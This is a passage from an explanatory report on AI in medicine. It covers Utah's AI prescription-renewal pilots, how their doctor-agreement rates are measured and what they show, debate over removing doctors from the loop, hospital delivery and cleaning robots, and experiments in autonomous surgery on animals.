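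In an August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and several co-authors say that AI gathers information from patients at least as well as doctors do, makes more accurate diagnoses and recommends sound treatments (reported in Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). The article relies heavily on simulated cases, and Emanuel acknowledges that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical practice.

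In a study of real patients, Doctronic, a US company whose AI system answers health questions online, compared its system with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Doctronic summarizes the results in the proposal attached to Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

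The gap between those two figures suggests that many of the patients had minor complaints. A cold and a mild sinus infection are different diagnoses, but the advice for both may be rest and fluids. High agreement on treatment in such cases is weak evidence about patients who would get the wrong drug if they were misdiagnosed.

Agreement with a clinician is also an imperfect measure because the clinician can be wrong. When experts reviewed the visits in which the diagnoses differed, they preferred the system's answer in 36.1 percent of them. If they reviewed all 95 such visits, the agreement rate counted about 34 of the system's answers as failures even though the experts preferred them to the clinician's.

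There is less evidence on ordering tests and on follow-up. The best of it comes from a pilot in Utah in which Doctronic's system renews prescriptions. The table includes the pilot's early results.

| Part of the decision | Evidence | Kind of patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Studies in the *JAMA* article | Mostly simulated | AI at least as good as doctors, in the authors' view |
| Tests | Utah pilot | Real | Doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for 9% of the renewals AI recommended |
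| Diagnosis | Doctronic's 500 visits | Real | Same main diagnosis as the clinician in 81% |
| Treatment | Utah pilot | Real | Doctors agreed with 91% of recommended renewals |
| Follow-up | Utah pilot | Real | No reports of serious harm in about three months |

Neither Doctronic's study nor the Utah pilot randomly assigned patients to an AI system or a doctor and then compared how many in each group became ill.

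### Systems that already decide alone

Some AI systems make a medical decision without a doctor, but each is limited to one question. Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices sight loss. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects this damage in photographs of the eye. Clinic staff take the photographs, and no doctor has to interpret them. The system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

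Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with diabetes take such a test and 100 of them have the disease it screens for. The system detects 90 percent of those who have it and clears 90 percent of those who don't. It refers 180 people to a specialist, half of them unnecessarily, and sends home 820, ten of whom have the disease. The specialist sees 180 patients instead of 1,000, and next year's test may detect the disease in the ten who were missed.

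A regulator can check almost everything that matters about this system. The input is always a set of eye photographs, and experts can examine the same eyes to establish the right answer. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who decides on treatment anyway. The maker can also exclude patients for whom the test is unsuitable, such as those who already have a diagnosis.

General medical care has no such short list of inputs and answers. Even for prescription renewals, a small part of general care, Doctronic's list in Utah has 192 drugs, which make 18,336 possible pairs, and many older patients take five or more drugs at once. No trial could test every combination, so a regulator has to judge the method from a sample.

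Public insurers are starting to treat such software as a separate service. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a federal proposal to move 21 billing codes into a new Medicare payment category in 2027. The codes include ones for retinal imaging AI for diabetic eye disease and software that interprets heart tracings. A payment code does not show that the software decides alone, since a doctor may still read the result.

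### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah suspended some of its rules to let a company, Doctronic, automate the much broader decision of whether to renew a prescription. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a programme, often called a sandbox, that lets companies test AI products current law does not allow. Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

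The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list of 192 drugs runs from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but leaves out controlled substances and injections. In the agreed procedure:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system compares the label with Surescripts, a national network that holds records of patients' prescriptions.
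3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness.
4. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they conflict or raise a safety concern, it passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist receives the prescription with a notice that AI produced it, and can also refer it to a doctor.

Doctors employed or hired by Doctronic check the system's work in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal after it goes out. From then on, doctors review a sample of 5 to 10 percent each month.

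These numbers are large enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm someone, there is a 78 percent chance that none of the first 250 would. After 1,250, the chance of having seen no such case is still 29 percent. The monthly samples would then miss at least nine in ten of the dangerous renewals, which would go unnoticed unless a patient or pharmacist reported them.

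Under the legal waiver, the state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its system renews a prescription under the agreement. The division made the same promise to doctors whose names appear on renewals they left to the system, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. The waiver also excuses the system from some telehealth duties, including keeping medical records and making them available to patients, but the waiver does not stop patients from suing.

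A state cannot waive federal law, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law, like Utah's, does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. It also reports that the FDA has signalled it will not intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA choosing not to act, whereas the makers of the retinal system have FDA authorisation.

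### Has any renewal gone out without a doctor?

Published reports give no sign that Doctronic's AI has renewed a prescription without a doctor's approval. About seven months into the Utah pilot, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle said that doctors were still involved, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported in October 2026 that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

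Nonalgorithmic cites figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. "Completed" more likely means that the AI handled the request up to a doctor's approval than that no doctor took part.

The pilot may have stayed in its first stage because the state counts renewals separately for each class of drug. The agreement sets the limit at 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class. The list has nine classes, so on that count Doctronic's doctors would have to check 2,250 renewals in advance. At fewer than 600 in nine months, that would take almost three years. The agreement lasts one year and allows one extension of up to a year.

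### Agreement rates of 91 and 97 percent

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both draw on the state's data sheet, and together they show why published agreement rates differ. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 percent of the time and otherwise wanted more information. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate.

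Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages give the following numbers.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agrees | 655 |
| First doctor wants more information, second agrees with the AI | 43 |
| Neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI passes the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor thinks this was right | 193 |
| Doctor thinks the AI was too cautious | 87 |

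The higher rate includes a second review that could only raise it, because the second doctor saw the 65 disputed cases but not the 655 on which the first doctor had agreed with the AI. If a second doctor had also reviewed those 655 and questioned 9 percent of them, both doctors would have approved only 596 of the 720 renewals, or 83 percent. The 91 percent figure is easier to interpret because it measures how often one doctor agreed with the AI on a single check.

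A more serious weakness of both rates is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they also lacked anything it failed to find out. Suppose the woman with low sodium asks to renew her chlorthalidone, which is on Utah's list. She doesn't mention her dizziness because she thinks it's due to her age, and the system has no recent blood test. The AI recommends renewal, the doctor reads its summary and agrees, and the case is counted as a success in the pilot.

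The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, while a full medical record also includes laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. It concedes that this additional information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

They still decided not to require a full record. Doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without one, and about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Requiring a full record could shut out many of the people who have the most trouble getting a renewal elsewhere. The memo cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicines contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year. The staff recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment,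 and ask those who refuse both why.

The staff argued that the list makes full records less important, partly because it already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo, they proposed requiring a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone and current laboratory values for patients on some blood thinners. They also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. They had reason to tighten the rules for these drugs, but the need to do so weakens their argument.

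### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In a letter of 20 April, the board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, notice side effects and check whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient may take an outdated treatment for months or years.

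The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel it at any time. These points answer the worry about patients in the first stage. They are less convincing as a reply to doctors who object to where the pilot is heading, because the first stage is meant to decide whether renewals can go ahead without a doctor's approval.

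In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, focused on the later stages. Its leaders wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently. They asked for independent studies of whether the system misses important problems, wrongly refuses renewals or works worse for some groups of patients. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If Doctronic's doctors have this bias, a high agreement rate is partly a result of their readiness to approve what the system recommends.

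The researchers could measure the bias by slipping 50 prescription renewals with known dangers into the doctors' queue, with no patient at risk, and counting how many the doctors stop. The doctors' agreement on ordinary cases would be good evidence if they stopped 48 of the 50, but not if they stopped only 20.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) adds the objection that automatic renewal, even if always correct, removes a check-up. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in, and may then find an unrelated problem. The agreement preserves some of these visits by limiting how many times patients may renew before they see a clinician.

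The pilot's safety record so far is good but short. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reported serious incidents, and Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It had planned to measure most benefits in later stages, so a long first stage also delays finding out whether the service helps patients.

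### Later pilots, with stricter rules

The state kept Doctronic's pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October 2026 it approved a second renewal service, from August AI. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the new service will have outside evaluators, better access to medical records and a formula for ranking drugs by risk. These changes address several of the critics' objections.

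Unlike Doctronic, a company called Nolla Health is now allowed to issue first-time prescriptions. Its system scores acne from photographs of the face and chooses among eight creams and gels. Doctors check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards, then review a monthly sample of at least 10 percent. Starting a drug is usually a bigger decision than renewing one, but a wrong acne cream may do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects that AI should not practise medicine on its own.

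Nolla must also meet two standards before its doctors can reduce their oversight, according to Holland & Knight. Its prescriptions must match the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95 percent of the time, and it must never miss a condition that rules a drug out. Whether a system meets the 95 percent standard can depend on how agreement is defined. Doctronic would fail if only the first doctor's verdict counted, but pass if a second doctor's approval also counted.

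### The argument that doctors will make AI worse

All these pilots treat a doctor's review as protection that the state can gradually remove. Emanuel and his co-authors argue in *JAMA* that the review will itself become a danger. Their argument, as Southwick reports it, runs as follows:

1. AI already equals or surpasses doctors at gathering information, making diagnoses and recommending treatment.
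2. It will continue to improve, and will clearly outperform doctors who work without it.
3. When AI alone does a task better than a person alone, the two together do worse than AI alone.
4. Keeping a doctor in the loop for such tasks will therefore probably harm patients.

They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some medical tasks, "maybe many", by 2030. In Cotra's terms, they predict that AI will reach supremacy in those tasks, as it has in chess.

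The claim about people and AI together needs the most support, because it does not follow from AI being better on average. A weaker doctor can still improve a stronger system's decisions if the doctor knows enough to catch the particular mistakes it makes. A nurse who has just seen a patient turn grey has information that even an accurate system lacks. How well people and AI perform together depends on how often people overrule the AI when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right.

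### When an override adds errors

Let *e* be the share of decisions that AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the doctor spoils. The share of wrong decisions after the doctor's review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The review adds more errors than it removes when (1 − *e*)*f* is greater than *ec*. Suppose a doctor corrects 60 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 1 percent of its correct decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, this gives:

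| AI accuracy | AI's errors | Doctor removes | Doctor adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 490 |
| 98% | 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| 99% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 6 | 100 | 104 |

The doctor is equally good in every row. Review stops helping once the AI is about 98.4 percent accurate, because the AI then makes so few errors that even rare mistaken overrides outnumber the corrections. Emanuel makes this point with a figure of 99.9 percent, and at that accuracy review by the doctor in the table results in ten times as many errors as the AI makes alone.

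Requiring a second doctor to confirm each override can change the result. Suppose the second doctor confirms 90 percent of the justified overrides and 20 percent of the mistaken ones. When the AI is 99 percent accurate, the two doctors correct 54 of its 100 errors and add 20, leaving 66. At 99.9 percent accuracy, they still make things worse, raising the number of errors from ten to about 25. Better review procedures raise the accuracy an AI must reach before doctors should leave the decisions to it, but they take more of the doctors' time.

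The table also counts all errors as equal. In Utah, an override usually means the doctor asks for more information, such as a blood test. If we take the second doctor's opinion as correct, the first doctor's reviews of 720 recommended renewals delayed 43 patients unnecessarily and stopped 22 premature renewals. The reviews therefore did more good than harm only if a premature renewal is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary delay, which is probably true for a blood thinner.

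Emanuel accepts that hospitals would also need doctors to treat patients when a power cut or a cyberattack shuts the computers down. Doctors who have stopped making decisions may lose the skill, so a hospital that removed them from routine cases would have to keep them in practice some other way.

### What a trial would need

Eric Topol, a cardiologist and prominent writer on medical AI, disputed the *JAMA* article's premise that AI already equals or surpasses doctors. He replied that the studies in the article did not come from real-world medicine, and that the case for AI's superiority "remains unproven". Simulated patients answer questions clearly and don't mix up their pills. A system could do better than doctors with such patients but worse in a clinic, where the doctor can see that someone is limping or frightened.

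Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in practice, and he blames the shortage of trials on unsettled rules about approval, liability and payment. Utah's pilot removes part of that obstacle, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether its patients do better or worse than others.

Two of Emanuel's co-authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, could profit if regulators let AI treat patients alone. Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online. These financial interests don't change the arithmetic of overrides, but readers should be more careful with the paper's choice of studies and its date of 2030.

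A randomised trial could settle much of this by assigning patients to AI alone, doctors alone, or doctors who use AI, and counting deaths and hospital admissions some months later. The trial would have to be large. If one renewal service seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 and its rival harmed two, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. By comparison, Doctronic received 2,317 requests in nine months.

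A trial on hospital wards could be smaller, because serious outcomes are more common there. But it would be harder to run safely, because a ward patient's condition can change within an hour. A doctor who reviews the AI's decisions the following week would be too late to protect the patient.

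## Physical work: cleaning, moving, nursing and surgery

Someone has to carry out every medical decision. A correctly prescribed drug still has to reach the right bed, and the patient may need help to sit up and swallow it. In the shops and the café that AI agents managed, employees did the physical work. A hospital without employees would need robots to do it, and robots have trouble with things that rarely matter in office work.

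Objects in a hospital vary in shape and seldom stay in the same place. A factory arm can repeat one movement because each part arrives in the same position, but a blanket lands differently every time someone drops it. The corridors are full of beds, visitors and people on crutches. A robot that leaves an isolation room may carry bacteria on its wheels into the next room unless somebody disinfects it first. Patients are also easy to injure, and a grip that a healthy adult would barely notice can tear the skin of a frail 90-year-old.

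As with Utah's prescription renewals, a short trial can easily miss the worst accidents because they are rare. If a robot catches a patient's oxygen tube on one trip in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 trips will probably record no such accident, but a fleet that makes a million trips will cause about 100.

### Cleaning a room after a patient leaves

When a patient goes home, a cleaner has to prepare the room for the next patient. The times below are invented, but the steps are typical.

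| Step | Minutes | Who or what can do it today |
|---|---|---|
| Look for belongings, needles and leftover medicines | 3 | Cleaner |
| Strip the bed, bag the linen and waste | 5 | Cleaner |
| Take the bags away | 4 | Delivery robot, once a cleaner has loaded it |
| Wipe the mattress, rails, table, call button and handles | 12 | Cleaner |
| Clean the bathroom | 8 | Cleaner |
| Wash the floor | 5 | Floor-cleaning robot in the open, cleaner in the corners |
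| Make the bed, restock and inspect | 8 | Cleaner |

Commercial robots can help with two steps that together take nine of the 45 minutes. The hospital saves less than nine minutes, because the cleaner still has to load one robot and move the chairs out of the other's way. Floor-cleaning machines are more useful in long corridors and entrance halls, where there is little to move.

Some hospitals add a cleaning step in which a robot kills bacteria with ultraviolet light. The light only works on surfaces it reaches. Dirt blocks it, so a cleaner has to wipe the room first, and everyone has to leave because the light harms eyes and skin. Light from a small lamp is a ninth as strong at three metres as at one, so it helps if the robot can drive to several positions. The robot doesn't replace any of the cleaner's steps, and the bed stays empty for longer.

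It is harder to show that this extra step protects patients than that it kills bacteria. A manufacturer needs only an afternoon and a few swabs to measure the share of bacteria the light kills. Suppose it destroys 99 percent of the bacteria left after cleaning, but only a fifth of the infections that patients catch in the hospital come from surfaces in their rooms. Infections would then fall by at most about 20 percent. If they fell from 1 percent of patients to 0.8 percent, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

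### Robots that carry medicines and samples

Robots have made more progress with carrying things. Aethon's TUG, one of the older hospital robots, tows carts of linen and meals. Diligent Robotics' Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, moves medicines, laboratory samples and supplies. It works in more than 25 US hospitals, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Almost all the published figures on Moxi come from the company or its customers.

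Staff decide what the Moxi robot should carry and where, and people still load and unload it. The robot drives there by itself and, on arrival, reads an employee's badge to confirm that the delivery has reached the right place, as Elevator World's *Moxi Autonomous Robot Completes 1 Million Deliveries* describes.

Doors and lifts once stopped most robots but no longer seem to be a serious obstacle. By the end of 2023, Diligent Robotics' Moxi hospital robots had opened hundreds of thousands of doors in a year and ridden lifts tens of thousands of times in one month, according to Robotics 24/7's *Diligent Robotics Raises $25M to Deploy Moxi Robots to Hospitals Nationwide*. The exact numbers are doubtful, because a later article in The Robot Report gives a total of only 125,000 lift rides, which the fleet would have passed within about six months at the earlier rate. The robots stayed in use,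 making some 600,000 deliveries between the two reports, so the company probably counted different things.

Crowds still slow Moxi down. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said the first version often had to move cautiously in busy corridors. The company claims that the second version, which it began delivering in August 2026, perceives its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster and can resolve more problems without help. The announcement doesn't include the number of deliveries Moxi completes for each time a person has to help it, which a hospital would also want to know.

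When the robot Moxi encounters a spill, it can only wait or drive around it. A person has to find out what the liquid is, keep people away and clean it up, using a mop for water or gloves and disinfectant for blood.

### How much staff time does a delivery robot save?

Children's Hospital Los Angeles says its Moxi robots, first two and now three, have made more than 40,000 deliveries and saved over 16,000 hours of staff time. That works out to about 24 minutes saved per delivery, which falls within the average of 20 to 26 minutes that Diligent, the robots' maker, gives for a Moxi task. The hospital seems to have assumed that an employee would have taken as long as the robot did.

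Earlier figures for the same hospital suggest that the assumption is generous. In its first four months there, Moxi made 2,500 deliveries, travelled 132 miles and reportedly saved 1,620 hours. A person walking at three miles an hour would cover that distance in 44 hours. Waiting for lifts and at the pharmacy counter would add time, but probably not enough to bring the total to 1,620 hours, which is about 37 times as long.

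Whether the robot pays for itself depends on how much staff time each delivery saves. Over about three years, 40,000 deliveries come to roughly 15 a day for each robot. If each delivery saves 24 minutes of work at $25 an hour, a robot is worth about $55,000 a year. If an employee could have done the same errand in eight minutes, it is worth about $18,000. Even the lower figure may undervalue the robot, because a nurse who stays on the ward can respond when a patient falls.

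### How the OECD rates robots

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI from level 1 to level 5 in nine areas. The ratings it released in June 2025 put robots at level 2 for both handling objects and "robotic intelligence", which means combining perception, movement and planning to do a job. The table gives some of the OECD's examples.

| Level | Handling objects | Robotic intelligence |
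|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from fixed positions | Robotic vacuum cleaner |
| 2 (rating in 2025) | Putting toy blocks in a container | Medical transport robot |
| 3 | Setting a table | Hospital robot that both transports and cleans |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher | Cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
| 5 | Helping a person get dressed | Home help for people with disabilities |

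By these examples, Moxi is a typical level 2 robot, and a robot that could also wash the floor would be at level 3. Much of the cleaner's job is harder still. Wiping a bed rail, for example, requires steady pressure on an awkward surface, and the OECD lists force-based work on surfaces at level 4.

Some of the OECD's ratings are clearly out of date. Its assessment of how well AI judges its own reasoning cites GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which many newer models have surpassed. The robot ratings are less outdated. Level 2 still fairly describes the robots hospitals use every day, though the best laboratory robots exceed it at particular tasks. The robots in the surgical experiments below handled soft, slippery tissue, which the OECD considers difficult for a level 2 robot, but each learned only one operation, and the scale gives higher ratings to robots that can handle many objects in many places.

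The OECD still relies on the indicators, which are the basis of its 2026 measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. But the indicators would be slow to reflect a breakthrough in handling objects, because the OECD found no comprehensive benchmark for levels 4 and 5.

### Lifting, washing and drawing blood

Nursing combines the hardest parts of handling objects with a patient who moves, talks and feels pain. Even lifting is a problem for today's lighter robots. Surgie, a humanoid robot that surgeons in San Diego controlled remotely in 2026, weighs 27 kilograms, according to New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery*. If its weight acts 15 centimetres behind its toes and it holds a load 30 centimetres in front of them, any load over 13.5 kilograms will tip it over, however strong its arms are. The loads nurses have to lift reach 19 kilograms on average.

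A heavier robot could lift more, but it would do more damage if it fell on someone. Hospitals already have hoists that can take a patient's whole weight. A nurse still has to roll the patient onto the sling, keep the tubes clear and notice if he turns pale, so the hoist takes over little besides the lifting.

The OECD's example of a level 5 task is dressing a patient. Washing a patient is probably at least as hard, because the robot has to press firmly enough to clean wet skin without hurting it. Nurses also check for pressure sores during the wash, so if a robot only washed patients, the hospital would have to arrange a separate inspection.

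Drawing blood may be easier to automate, since an ultrasound scanner can locate the vein and the needle travels only a short distance. The rest of the task is less predictable. Somebody has to confirm the patient's identity, steady a trembling arm, and react if the patient faints or pulls away.

Even simple errands can pose medical risks when they involve patients. Thomaz told Elevator World that many hospitals want Moxi to do more for patients, and Diligent is considering having it deliver pillows and water. But an operation may have to be postponed if the patient drinks a glass of water just before it, and a patient who has had a stroke may choke on the water. The robot would need access to accurate, current records of each patient's restrictions.

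### Part of a gallbladder operation

Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. In these operations the surgeon sits at a console and controls every movement. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial surgical robots as having no autonomy.

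The best-known attempt to change this comes from Johns Hopkins University. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. The robot had to clip the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body, then cut the tubes between the clips. It succeeded without human help on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen before. In a whole operation, a surgeon also has to reach the gallbladder, expose the tubes and free the gallbladder from the liver.

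Two AI models control the robot. The first processes the camera images and outputs a short instruction in English, and the second turns the instruction into movements. The first model also checks for errors. If the gripper has missed its target, for example, the model replaces the normal instruction with a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me".

The robot learned to recover from mistakes because the researchers deliberately put the instruments in bad positions in some demonstrations and then showed how to continue from there. In one video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the robot is about to clip both tubes together when the first model corrects it.

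Recovering from mistakes matters because the operation has many parts. *ImitateCholec*, a published set of about 18,000 such demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, divides the clipping and cutting into 17 tasks. If the robot had a 10 percent chance of making a mistake on each task, and every mistake ended the operation, it would finish only 17 percent of operations. If it could correct nine out of ten mistakes, it would finish 84 percent. A robot that misses the gallbladder can reach for it again if it has not damaged anything, whereas a clerk's agent cannot correct an appeal after sending it to an insurer.

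Eight successes are a small sample. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would succeed eight times in a row about 6 percent of the time. US surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 would affect 700 patients each year.

The tissue was also dead, so it did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The researchers did imitate blood with red dye, and the robot performed well even though it had not seen the dye in training.

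### Tests on living animals

Robots had already done single tasks in living animals. Yee and colleagues cite an earlier robot, STAR, that joined sections of intestine using markers and hand-written planning software. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) reports that a robot there, trained in simulation, held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in live animals.

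Another approach gives the robot one limited task for the whole operation. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the camera throughout complete operations that a surgeon performed on live animals. The surgeon had a better view and reported a lower workload than with a human assistant. Hospitals may well accept automatic cameras before automatic cutting, because aiming a camera badly is usually much less dangerous than a cutting error, which can be fatal.

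Yee and colleagues went further in September 2026, when a robot removed the appendix from live rabbits. They attached sensors to ordinary hand-held surgical instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes, of a surgeon operating on four rabbits. They trained an AI model on these recordings, then had it control two robot arms to operate on four other rabbits.

In each rabbit, the surgeon inserted the instruments and handed over control. The robot was to grasp the appendix, lift it, bring up the second instrument and cut by passing an electric current through the tissue. The surgeon pressed a key to start each phase and could take over at any moment. The robot completed the operation in three rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started too close to the limit of its joints, so the safety software stopped it and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits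 were alive a week later.

The robot could cut, but the surgeon had to announce each phase because the software meant to recognise it had failed. The software's labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6 percent of the time, apparently because that day's camera produced images that differed from the training images. This sensitivity to different images is a serious weakness in a hospital, where cameras, lighting and patients all vary.

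Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) reports an operation with no human assistance. That would be a larger step than the rabbit experiment, but a news report is weaker evidence than a paper that lists every animal and every failure.

The robots made no decisions in the San Diego operations with Surgie. In one, a humanoid robot removed a gallbladder from a large live animal with a human assistant, and in another, two humanoids did so together. Surgeons were steering both of those humanoids, although New Atlas writes that the robots finished the operation "solo".

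| Robot | Patient | Who chooses the next step | Who guides the instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRT-H | Organs from dead pigs | AI | AI |
| Rabbit appendix robot | Live rabbits | Surgeon | AI |
| San Diego humanoids | Large live animals | Surgeons | Surgeons |
| Da Vinci | People | Surgeon | Surgeon |

In these four cases, the more harm a mistake could do, the less freedom the robot has. This is partly due to caution, so the robots might be able to do more than the table shows if researchers let them try. The pattern also means that the most impressive claim of autonomy comes from the case with no patient.

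### Is control the only thing missing?

Some people expect better AI to solve robot control soon, as it did writing and programming. Remote control is a good argument for this view. If a surgeon can remove a gallbladder through a humanoid robot, the robot's hands and joints must be good enough for the task, and it lacks software that can replace the surgeon. Robot bodies may also become cheap. New Atlas cites a Morgan Stanley projection that China will produce 446,000 humanoids a year by 2030.

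The optimists can also point out that robots have had little training data. The pig robot learned from about 20 hours of demonstrations and the rabbit robot from just over two. Da Vinci robots record the surgeon's movements as a by-product. If an average procedure takes an hour, one year's procedures contain more than three million hours of movement. Sensors like those in the rabbit experiment could add recordings of surgery with hand-held instruments, which is still more common than robotic surgery. Hospitals and patients would have to agree to the recordings being used to train robots, and most recordings would contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

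More data and a closer fit to it do not guarantee a safer robot, however. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator before operating on live animals. In one series of tests, they let training change progressively more of the model's vision system. The model's predictions of the surgeon's movements steadily improved, but the share of runs in which the robot put dangerous strain on the point where the instrument enters the body rose from 6 to 69 percent. This was probably because small errors carried the robot into positions that no surgeon had recorded, where accurate imitation did not help.

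A more general model, GR00T-H, did no better. Its developers trained it on data from many medical robots, and Yee and colleagues trained it further for the task, but it never completed the approach to the appendix in the same simulator. The best specialised design completed it in 81 percent of runs. A hospital cannot yet buy one robot model and expect it to learn each new procedure from a few examples, though general models may improve quickly, as language models did.

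The opposing view is that hardware, reliability and cost will hold robots back even if the AI improves. Evidence from remotely controlled robots also supports this view. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* reports that the humanoids needed recalibrating several times during surgery and the procedures took much longer than with specialised robots. Skilled surgeons were controlling the humanoids, so better AI alone would not remove these delays. One of those surgeons, Shanglei Liu, expects the humanoids to get faster, and notes that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours, while the same operation now takes 30 minutes.

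Small hardware faults can also look like failures of AI. In an early version of the equipment for the rabbit experiment, the depth sensor lagged about a third of a second behind the sensors for the instrument's angle. When the researchers corrected for the delays, the robot lifted the appendix safely in 81 percent of simulated runs, up from 19 percent, with the same model and demonstrations.

Robots also wear out, need charging and depend on suppliers. The new Moxi can work for up to 18 hours a day, so a hospital needs four to keep three on duty at all times. The first version stood on a wheeled base from Fetch Robotics, which Zebra Technologies bought for $290 million in 2021. By December 2025 Zebra was closing that business, which another company has since bought. Diligent designed the new Moxi so that it could switch to a different base. Diligent, which had robots in more than 25 hospitals,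 sold for a modest $29 million in January 2026.

How much these problems matter depends on the job, because some robots are useful long before they are reliable. If a delivery robot gets stuck once in 50 trips, a hospital that makes 45 deliveries a day needs someone to free it about once a day, and the other 44 trips still save time. A surgical robot with the same failure rate would need a surgeon beside it during every operation, because a bleeding patient cannot wait for a surgeon to arrive. It would save almost none of the surgeon's time until it could handle nearly every emergency itself.

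## Making the parts work together in a whole organisation

A hospital could work badly even if it had one agent that billed without errors, another that prescribed as well as any doctor, and robots that could clean a room and wash a patient. This is because these functions share beds, staff and information. For example, perfect prescribing does little for a patient stuck in a corridor because nobody has cleaned a room.

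### Information lost between departments

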